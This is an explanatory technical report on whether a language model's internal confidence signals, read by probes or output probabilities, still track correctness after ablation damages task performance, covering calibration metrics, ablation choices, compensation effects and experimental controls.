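# Do a language model's internal confidence signals survive when its task performance is destroyed?

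## Confidence signals, probes and ablation: what a reader needs first

An internal confidence signal is a quantity that helps predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Researchers compute it from the model's activations (the intermediate values of its calculation) or from its output probabilities. This report examines what happens to such signals when researchers damage the model until it can no longer do the task. If a signal survived, it might seem to be evidence that the model monitors its own processing.

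Suppose, hypothetically, that a model answers 700 of 1,000 trivia questions correctly. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and its scores separate the right answers from the wrong ones well. The researcher then ablates several of the model's layers, which means removing their contribution during a run by replacing their output with zero, an average or another value. The model now gets only 50 questions right, but the probe still ranks the questions much as it did before, and the researcher reports that the probe still works.

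That report is hard to interpret, because the probe may have been picking out easy questions all along and "still works" could mean several things. The closest real experiment is in *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the output of layers with zeros in eight models of two to thirteen billion parameters and compared the change in accuracy with the change in a probe's output. The paper concluded that accuracy and the probe's output depend largely on the same parts of the network, which is rather different from what the invented case suggests.

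People want to use confidence signals to catch a model's errors, so the signals need to stay reliable when the model fails. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a clinical system that should answer "I don't know" when evidence conflicts or patient information is missing, so that a clinician takes over the case. Teplica and colleagues mention auditing in medicine and law. A score that drops along with accuracy is working as intended. A score that turns to noise as the model breaks is useless for catching errors, and one that stays high is worse, because it leads people to accept bad answers. Teplica and colleagues had to account for misleadingly high scores in their design. They note that interventions which severely damage a model may increase the probe's output, though such interventions generally do not make the model more correct.

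### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, so at any depth that vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

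Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and what a head does is move information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of what it finds there, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. If the question is about the owner of Google Street View, attention heads have to bring information from those tokens to the end of the question, where the answer will start. The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ updates the vector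 $x_i$ at position $i$ as follows:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Modern models also rescale the vector to a standard size before each part processes it, a step called layer normalisation. Llama 2 7B, one of the models in *SCIURus*, repeats the whole procedure in 32 layers, and Gemma 2 9B repeats it in 42.

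After the last layer comes the prediction. *VISIT* (2023) sets out the order for models like GPT-2: the vector at the last position goes through a final normalisation, then through a matrix that converts it into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(\text{token } k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

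If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can delete one component's output and the rest of the calculation will still run, although every later component receives an altered input. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A trace of confidence from an early layer could therefore, in principle, remain readable after the later layers have stopped working properly. But a probe attached to the last layer reads the same vector that the model uses to compute its answer, and it would be surprising if damage to that vector never affected the probe.

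### Four confidence signals and where to read them

The output probability is the easiest signal to obtain. Researchers read it from the softmax at the positions where the model produces its answer, usually as the probability of the top token (the maximum softmax probability, or MSP) or as the entropy of the whole distribution, $H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Both measures are rough guides for open-ended questions. Teplica and colleagues object that token probabilities mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model asked to name the first US president can split its probability between "Washington" and "George", even though both refer to the same person. Lettered multiple-choice options remove most of that problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What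 They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models' probabilities on such questions matched their success rates well.

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a probe's estimate of how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. The probe computes it from the hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at the last token of the question, before the model generates any of its answer, so P(IK) for a given question is the same whether the model then samples a right answer or a wrong one.

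A probe can also read the hidden state at the answer's last token or just after it, and such a probe can score the two runs differently. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of confidence estimation across languages, trains probes at both the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. The position matters in ablation experiments because ablation usually changes the answer text. The hidden state at the answer then reflects both the new text and the damage to the model, whereas the one a P(IK) probe reads reflects only the damage, since the question is unchanged.

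Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". This requires no access to the model's internals, so it is popular for commercial systems that hide their token probabilities. Stated confidence is not itself an internal signal, but it seems to rest on one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and traced the stated confidence back to the newline token directly after the answer. Information about confidence gathers there in the middle layers, and the model later carries it to the place where it states a rating. This method can fail under ablation, because a model that cannot produce coherent language will not produce a usable confidence rating, whatever its activations contain. Teplica and colleagues report that zeroing an early or late MLP layer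 sometimes has this effect.

One popular method, P(True), falls between these types because it asks the model about confidence but takes the score from an output probability. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the softmax probability of the "True" option as the score.

In most cases, the activations seem to hold information that the output probabilities lack. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) tests a probe that follows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The probe beats MSP on 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, and it gains most where MSP does worst. Because the probe also takes MSP as an input, a version restricted to the activations gives a fairer comparison, and it beats MSP on 35 of the 45.

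### Training a probe, and the origin of P(IK)

The standard probe is a logistic classifier. Let $h$ be the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a single number. The probe's output is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

When $w \cdot h + b$ is 0 the output is 0.5, and when it is 2 the output is about 0.88. Training sets $w$ and $b$. The output depends only on how far $h$ extends along the direction of $w$, so anything that moves $h$ further in that direction raises the output, whatever the cause. This is one way a model could show high confidence after its task performance has been destroyed.

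The labels come from the model's own performance. Teplica and colleagues had each model answer every question 32 times, with five worked examples in the prompt to fix the format, and marked an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer as a run of characters. The share of correct answers became the target $y$. If the model got a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. They saved the last-layer hidden state at the end of each question and adjusted the probe to minimise the binary cross-entropy,

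$$L = -\left[\, y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p) \,\right]$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $y$. They used between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task and kept a fifth of them back for testing.

Labels made this way contain mistakes. When Teplica and colleagues checked the automatic marking by hand, it was right for 98 of 100 answers on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, but for only 86 of 100 on another set, WebQuestions. Most of the errors on WebQuestions were acceptable answers marked wrong because they were in an unexpected format. A damaged model may well format its answers more oddly than an intact one, so such errors are worth checking for.

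Probes differ in what they predict and which layers they read. The probes in *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a comparison across five recent open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, predict whether the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token is right or wrong. *Shared Doubt* uses a probe that reads every layer. It projects each layer's hidden state onto one shared direction, weights the results by layer and adds them up. Reading every layer gives the probe more chances to detect a surviving signal, but also exposes it to damage in more layers.

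Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(IK). They added an extra output, a "value head", to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and read it at the last token of the question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training loss was again cross-entropy.

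Kadavath and colleagues finetuned the entire model along with the new head, so training could create a confidence signal as well as find an existing one. The logistic probes used in later work are trained on saved activations, which does not change the model, so they can only detect a signal that is already there. Results from one method may therefore not hold for the other.

The trained signal responded sensibly to changes in the information available to the model. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the figure to 78%, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles. Still, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer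 the question, a concern that has applied to every such probe since.

### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores near 0.7 are correct.

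Five questions are enough to see the difference. Suppose a model gets three right and two wrong, and compare three sets of scores.

| | Answer | Original scores | Scores halved | Same score throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Question 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Question 3 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Question 4 | right | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
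| Question 5 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Mean score** (accuracy is 0.60) | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs. With the original scores, the right answer ranks higher in five of them (the exception is question 4 against question 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every score changes neither the order nor the AUROC, but the average score is now 0.30, while the model is right 60% of the time. If every question gets a score of 0.60 instead, the average matches the model's accuracy, but the scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

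A mean score that matches the share of correct answers is the weakest form of calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a stricter measure. Kadavath and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions by score into ten equal groups, taking the gap between mean score and share correct in each group, and averaging the gaps. Kumaran and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it was reasonably well calibrated but only moderately good at distinguishing errors from correct answers. The Brier score, in the last row of the table, reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower is better, and a constant score of 0.5 gives 0.25.

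In real data too, a signal can rank questions well while its scores are too high or too low overall. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.928, higher than the 0.864 on trivia itself, but the Brier score was a poor 0.194. When they added arithmetic and two other tasks to the training, the AUROC rose slightly to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042. The trivia-trained signal's scores had mostly been at the wrong level. On LAMBADA, a passage-completion test, that signal had a Brier score of 0.431, considerably worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get, because it gave low scores to almost everything.

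If the five-question model is damaged so that it gets only question 1 right, but its scores do not change, the AUROC rises from 0.83 to a perfect 1 because question 1 still has the highest score. The mean score is still 0.60, but accuracy falls to 0.20. Someone who accepts answers with a score above 0.5 would still accept the same three, but two of them would now be wrong instead of one.

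## Damaging the model and placing the probe

To test whether a confidence signal survives damage to a model, the researcher has to choose which components to remove, what to put in place of their output, and where to place the probe relative to them. A poor choice can make a signal seem to survive when it could not have changed, or destroy a signal that did not depend on the removed components.

### What replaces the removed output

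Removing a component $A$ means replacing $A(x)$, the vector it adds to the residual stream on input $x$, with a different vector (adding nothing is the same as adding zeros). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the main replacements.

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The same vector for every input, often unlike anything in a normal run |
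| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]$, the average over many inputs | The same vector for every input, nearer the normal range |
| Resample | $A(X')$ for another input, drawn at random | A realistic vector with information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with the relevant information edited out | A realistic vector that still fits most of the input |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))$ | The constant vector that changes the predictions least |

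In the last row, $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement hurts the model. It deletes what the component had computed about the input. It may also "spoof" the later layers, giving them false information so that they process the input as if it were a different one or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the component's information about the input completely, so any harm beyond what the optimal constant causes must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on sentences in which one of two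 named people gives something away and the model has to supply the other name. For the median component, mean ablation raised the loss three times as much as the optimal constant did, resampling nearly six times as much, and zeroing nine times as much.

Each of these methods may itself change a confidence probe's score. Zeroing a layer may lower accuracy mainly because later layers receive an unfamiliar vector, and the same vector may push the probe's score up or down. Resampling may take the replacement output from an easy question, and that output may carry a trace of high confidence. The optimal constant gives the clearest evidence that the task depends on a component. But the procedure picks the constant that best preserves the model's predictions, and that constant could still shift the probe's score.

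Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differ in one attribute, and studied the neurons that carry a model's True/False verdict. If such a neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

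A dose of 1 leaves the model intact. At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it takes the value it has on the other statement in the pair. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −2, well past the value for "false". If the activations are 5 and 3, setting it to zero is a dose of −4. Zeroing the neuron therefore applies doses that vary from pair to pair and that the experimenter didn't choose.

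Papers also differ in what they mean by "mean ablation". In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), it means replacing a head's attention weights with equal weights, so that position $i$ (counting from zero) gives weight $1/(i+1)$ to itself and to each earlier position. The head still outputs an average of information from the current input, so this removes less than replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs.

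### Which components to remove

The simplest unit to damage is the attention or MLP output of a whole layer, which Teplica and colleagues zeroed in *SCIURus*. Zeroing this much can destroy the model's fluency as well as its ability to answer correctly. In larger models, it can also have too little effect. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weight matrices and scored the resulting text for symptoms of language impairment. Damage to a single layer produced many symptoms in models of about one billion parameters, but at seven billion they detected symptoms only after damaging several layers at once.

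Roll and colleagues also used partial damage, zeroing each weight in a matrix with probability $s$, at severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Researchers studying confidence could plot accuracy and the probe's performance against severity to see which falls first. Roll and colleagues treat such damage as a stress test of the model's behaviour, not as evidence of what a component normally does.

Removing components one at a time can miss those that work together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines sets of attention heads that produce a target effect when removed together. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, removing only one head never produced the effect.

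Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use random subsets instead. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates a random fraction of all components, records the model's output on one example, and repeats this thousands of times with new subsets. A linear regression then gives each component a weight $w_i$, so that with subset $C'$ removed the output is approximately

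$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Shah and colleagues ran 50,000 ablations on an image classifier with 2,306 components, ablating a tenth of the components each time. They then tested the regression on new subsets. Its predictions matched the real outputs better than those of a leave-one-out method, which estimates each weight by ablating that component alone. The same was true for two larger image classifiers. They warn that ablation shifts activations away from their normal range, so the weights describe the effect of that shift rather than the effect of removing a component.

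COAR would suit a confidence experiment because one set of ablation runs can provide the data for two regressions, one predicting whether the answer is correct and the other predicting the probe's score. If the same components have large weights in both, accuracy and confidence depend on the same parts of the model. However, COAR assumes that the effects of ablating individual components add together, which is a poor assumption when one component can compensate for the loss of another.

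### Selective damage in Llama-3.1-8B

The most useful way to damage the model for this question is to remove one skill and leave the rest working. If the model can still process a question and write fluent text, a loss of confidence is harder to dismiss as general breakdown. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this and applies it to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each.

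To find the heads that matter for mathematics, they zero about 2% of the 1,024 heads and measure accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They repeat this for 100 random selections, balanced so that each head is off about equally often. Then they solve a regression known as the Lasso:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert x \rVert_1$$

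Here $y$ lists the accuracies from the $n$ runs, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $\Phi$ records which heads were turned off in each run, and $\hat{x}_j$ estimates the effect of removing head $j$. The last term pushes most estimates to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter. They then zero the five heads with the most negative estimates and test the damaged model on the full datasets.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Five chosen heads | Five random heads |
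|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | +0.9 |
| Average of four general tests | −1.0 | −1.1 |

The damage was severe and quite specific. It depended little on the replacement value, since mean ablation of the five chosen heads lowered scores by 36.3 points on GSM8K and 55.4 on arithmetic.

Bair and colleagues add a step to the recipe to filter out "universal heads", which turn up for almost every task. Removing one such head in an early layer lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests, and the model then gave extremely low likelihoods to all the options on multiple-choice questions. If a confidence signal also collapsed after that removal, the result would only show that the model was broken.

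The chosen set is also somewhat unstable. With 100 runs, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads found by removing every head one at a time, although two heads account for most of the loss on GSM8K. Anyone using the recipe should repeat the search with several random seeds. Bair and colleagues measured only task performance, so we don't know whether a confidence probe would also become less accurate when arithmetic fails.

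### Code that removes the wrong thing

A head ablation can also go wrong in the code. Suppose an attention layer has $H$ heads with outputs $z_1, \dots, z_H$. The layer joins them end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{Attn} = [z_1, \dots, z_H]\, W_O$$

Setting $z_h$ to zero before multiplication by $W_O$ removes head $h$. An easy mistake is to zero a head-sized slice of the layer's final output instead. By then $W_O$ has mixed the heads together, so every number in that slice contains contributions from all of them, and the numbers outside it still contain contributions from head $h$.

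Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. The test was a copying task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads both ways and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five most important heads in one set were among the top five in the other. The faulty version still changed the model's output, so the results alone would not have revealed the mistake. Huang's code therefore includes tests that the ablation zeroes exactly the intended slice of the input to $W_O$, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output.

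A similar mismatch can arise between the probe and the cut. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that, for Pythia models, the last entry in a standard library's list of hidden states is taken after the final normalisation, while the earlier entries are taken before it. Someone who trains a probe on that last entry and then intervenes on the layer's raw output is working with two different vectors.

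### Compensation by later layers

Even a correct cut can have less effect than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred token. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

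They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the preferred token's logit, and lower it less when an attention layer that raised it is removed. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The MLP effect requires no new activity. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP always removes 70% of whatever was added. The net contribution is 3, so removing the attention layer lowers the logit by 3 instead of 10.

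Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair in general works like this. They call a neuron or other small unit a counterweight if it already opposes the signal in the intact model. When they varied the signal's dose $\lambda$, a unit's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$ for counterweights. Of the 81 units they tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ablation then only releases an opposition that was there all along. They mention *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) as a source for another explanation, that part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, but in their own audit rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. Their evidence comes mainly from one True/False task, so the claim that there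 is a single mechanism may be too strong.

Compensation also changes as the damage grows. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one steadily increased the net response of the backup components, while heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all their effect. The effect of removing a component can therefore depend on what has already been removed.

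The probe's position affects how to interpret a surviving confidence signal. A probe immediately after the cut reads the damaged residual stream, whereas a probe several layers later reads one that other components may have partly restored. If the signal is weak at the first position and strong at the second, compensation is a likely reason. The stronger signal would be poor evidence of self-monitoring if the restoration came from a fixed coefficient like the one Ahmad and colleagues describe.

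### Why removing one direction is not enough

Some experiments remove only a direction in activation space. The researcher trains a probe to read a property that the task seems to need, takes its weight vector scaled to length one, $\hat{w}$, and subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

A change in accuracy, or the lack of one, can show whether the model needed the property only if the property has actually disappeared from the layer. If it has, a large fall suggests that the model needed the property, and no fall suggests that it did not.

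Jiang tested this by training a new probe on the activations after the removal. The models were small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity). The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In a transformer trained on brackets, for example, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. Jiang explains the result with the example of a hidden state that stores a value $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy and the researcher deletes it, the state becomes $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy.

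Iterative nullspace projection is a more thorough method. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. On parity and a related permutation task, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. The single-direction test had therefore wrongly suggested that the models did not need the probed property.

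Even the thorough method removes only what a linear probe can read. In one run, a parity model kept solving the task after a linear probe could no longer read the bit's value at that layer. In larger pretrained models, Jiang's limit of 256 directions was often too small, and only 4 of 16 cases reached chance. So if removing one task direction lowers accuracy but the confidence probe still works, that does not show that confidence survived without the task information, which may still be in the layer.

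### Where the probe reads

McGrath and colleagues note that ablating a layer can change the outputs only of layers downstream of it. This is easy to overlook when a probe is involved. Two ablations illustrate the point in a 32-layer model whose P(IK) probe reads the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the question.

```
Cut at layer 10

 1 ... 9 --> [10 removed] --> 11 ... 15 --> 16 ... 32 --> answer
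 same                         altered |     altered       altered
                                      +--> probe: can change

Cut at layer 20

 1 ... 15 --> 16 ... 19 --> [20 removed] --> 21 ... 32 --> answer
 same    |    same                           altered       altered
         +--> probe: cannot change
```

If the researcher cuts layer 10, layers 11 to 15 run on altered input, and a probe at layer 15 may fail. Cutting layer 20 leaves everything up to layer 15 running exactly as in the intact model, so the probe gives every question the same score as before, even if the answers turn to nonsense. Because the probe is guaranteed to survive in this second case, its survival is not evidence about confidence.

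Damage that starts after the question cannot affect a probe at the question's last token, because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. A layer-15 probe at the end of the answer can change even when the damage is at layer 20, because the damaged model may generate a different answer, which the probe's reading reflects. To separate the effect of the text from that of the damage, a researcher can feed the intact model's answer to the damaged model and read the probe at the end of that answer.

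The cut at layer 20 is still worth running as a check on the code. If any P(IK) score changes, either the cut or the probe is in the wrong place. The AUROC may change even if the scores don't, because the damaged model gets different questions right. A last-layer probe like the one in *SCIURus* largely avoids the problem of reading activations from before the cut, since the layers a researcher might cut all feed into it. A probe that combines all layers, as in *Shared Doubt*, is harder to interpret because the layers before the cut contribute exactly what they did in the intact model.

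### Freezing or refitting the probe

A frozen probe is the right choice when the question is whether a monitor built for the intact model would go on working. If the damage moves the hidden state from $h$ to $h'$, the number that enters the probe's logistic function changes by

$$w \cdot (h' - h)$$

A shift that is the same for every question affects only calibration, but one that varies between questions can also change the ranking. A frozen probe may therefore fail because the confidence information has moved to another direction, even though none is lost.

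If the frozen probe fails but a refitted one works, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer find the information at the probed layer. It makes sense to run the frozen probe first, then refit it and report both results.

Refitting the probe requires new labels, and a severely damaged model may give too few correct answers. A model with 5% accuracy on 1,000 questions gives only 50, and a test set containing a fifth of the questions would include about ten of them, too few for a reliable AUROC. The intact model's labels would be more balanced, but a probe trained on them shows whether the damaged activations still predict which questions the model used to get right. A refitted probe also learns from scratch, so it may learn how hard the questions are even if the intact model's confidence signal is gone.

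### Random controls

Removing almost any component can hurt a model, so a result for chosen components needs a comparison with random ones. Bair and colleagues used five random heads as a simple control. Huang's controls are stricter. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples, then measured the average effect of removing them on the other half. Huang compared this effect with that of 1,000 random draws of five heads, and of another 1,000 draws that excluded the chosen heads but took the same number from each layer. Matching the layers was important because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers. Removing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones.

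The evidence that these heads mattered specifically for copying was weaker. Huang compared the heads' effect on copying with their effect on arithmetic, and the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Huang's controls also average the effects of heads removed one at a time. This takes little compute, but an experiment that removes five heads together needs controls that remove five random heads together, because joint effects can differ greatly from single ones.

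When an experiment deletes directions from a model, the control is to delete a random subspace of the same dimension. This control is less informative when the subspace is large. In Jiang's bracket task, deleting 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional transformer removed 59% of its accuracy above chance, so the 93% loss from deleting 100 probe directions is hard to interpret. The difference was much clearer with 32 directions, where deleting random directions removed 4% and deleting probe directions removed 83%.

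Removing the same number of random heads is not quite enough as a control for confidence. Removing five random heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy by about six points, so a probe that still works afterward has been tested on a model with very little damage. A second control should remove enough random heads to lower accuracy as much as removing the chosen heads does. If the confidence signal falls equally in both models, the drop probably reflects general damage. If it falls much further when the chosen heads are removed, the signal probably depends on the parts of the model that do the task.

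## Measuring what survived

For every question, an ablation experiment produces an answer and a confidence score from the intact model and another pair from the damaged model. Different ways of comparing these pairs can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. A claim that confidence "survived" may refer to any of four results.

### Four results that count as survival

A confidence signal can look robust because its average stays the same, even though it has failed as a monitor. If a probe's mean score stays at 0.70 while the damage cuts accuracy from 70% to 20%, the scores no longer reflect how often the model is right.

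Confidence may stay calibrated, with scores falling with accuracy. This is better, but a probe that scored every question 0.20 after the damage would also count as calibrated if that matched the reduced accuracy, and its scores would not show which answers to trust. The drop from 0.70 would still warn users that something had gone wrong. It counts as evidence only if the probe is frozen, because a researcher can bring any probe's average down to 0.20 by recalibrating it on the damaged model's results.

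The model's confidence scores may still separate right answers from wrong ones, even if they are all much too high. A user could then check the lowest-scoring answers first, but could not treat a score as the probability that the answer is right.

Finally, a refitted probe may still decode correctness from the damaged activations, but part of its information comes from the new labels, which mark the answers that are now wrong. Suppose the damage destroys arithmetic and spares everything else. A refitted probe can reach a high AUROC just by detecting arithmetic questions and predicting that the model will get them wrong. A probe fitted to the intact model's activations with the same new labels would work just as well.

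Some studies use a simpler measure, which is how often the model's claim about whether it knows an answer agrees with whether it gets the answer right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) show why this is unreliable in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 90% agreement by always claiming to know. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of three commercial models, at 91%, but was the worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Damage can even raise agreement. A model with 70% accuracy that always answers "yes, I know" scores 70%, but if damage cuts its accuracy to 20% and makes it always answer "no", it scores 80%.

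### Whose correctness does the signal predict?

Suppose an intact model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and a mean score of 0.70. After the damage, the model still gets 200 of those 700 right, but none of the other 300. Which 200 it gets right is unrelated to the probe's scores. The scores themselves do not change, as happens when the damage comes after the layer that the probe reads.

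Mean confidence is now 50 points above accuracy. The AUROC depends on whose answers the researcher uses as labels. With the intact model's answers it is still 0.80, because neither the scores nor the labels have changed. The damaged model has 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones, and the wrong ones include 500 that the intact model got right and 300 that it got wrong. Since the damage struck the 700 without regard to score, an answer that is still right outranks a newly wrong one only half the time. It outranks one of the 300 old errors 80% of the time, as before. The AUROC for the damaged model's answers is therefore

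$$\frac{500}{800}(0.5) + \frac{300}{800}(0.8) = 0.61$$

With this many questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.57 to 0.66, so the probe predicts the damaged model's errors significantly better than chance. But its scores contain no information about the damage. All the discrimination comes from the 300 questions that the model could not answer even before it was damaged.

Both 0.80 and 0.61 are correct AUROCs for the same probe, so a paper has to state whether the signal is predicting the correctness of the intact model's answers or the damaged model's. Using the intact model's answers tests whether the signal still reflects what the model used to know, while using the damaged model's answers tests whether it would catch the errors the model makes now.

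### The flipped-item test

A stricter test leaves out the 300 old errors. Of the 700 questions that the intact model got right, the damaged model still gets 200 right, and the other 500 are flipped items. The researcher computes the AUROC for separating these two groups with the damaged model's scores. In the example it is 0.5, so the probe does no better than chance at identifying which answers the damage ruined.

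A signal can respond to damage and still fail this test. If every score in the example had dropped by 0.50, the mean would match the new accuracy, but the questions would be ranked in the same order and the flipped-item AUROC would still be 0.5. Such a signal would show that the model was doing worse overall, but not on which questions.

Passing the test does not prove much without a baseline, because damage rarely strikes at random. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues on quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. They found that the loss fell disproportionately on questions where the full model already had low confidence. Suppose, in the example, that all 200 answers that stay right come from the top-scoring half of the 700. The 500 flipped items are then the 350 in the bottom half and 150 from the top half. An answer that is still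 right always outranks a flipped item from the bottom half, and outranks one from the top half half the time, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{350}{500}(1) + \frac{150}{500}(0.5) = 0.85$$

The scores still have not changed. They pass the test easily because they showed which answers were fragile before any damage occurred.

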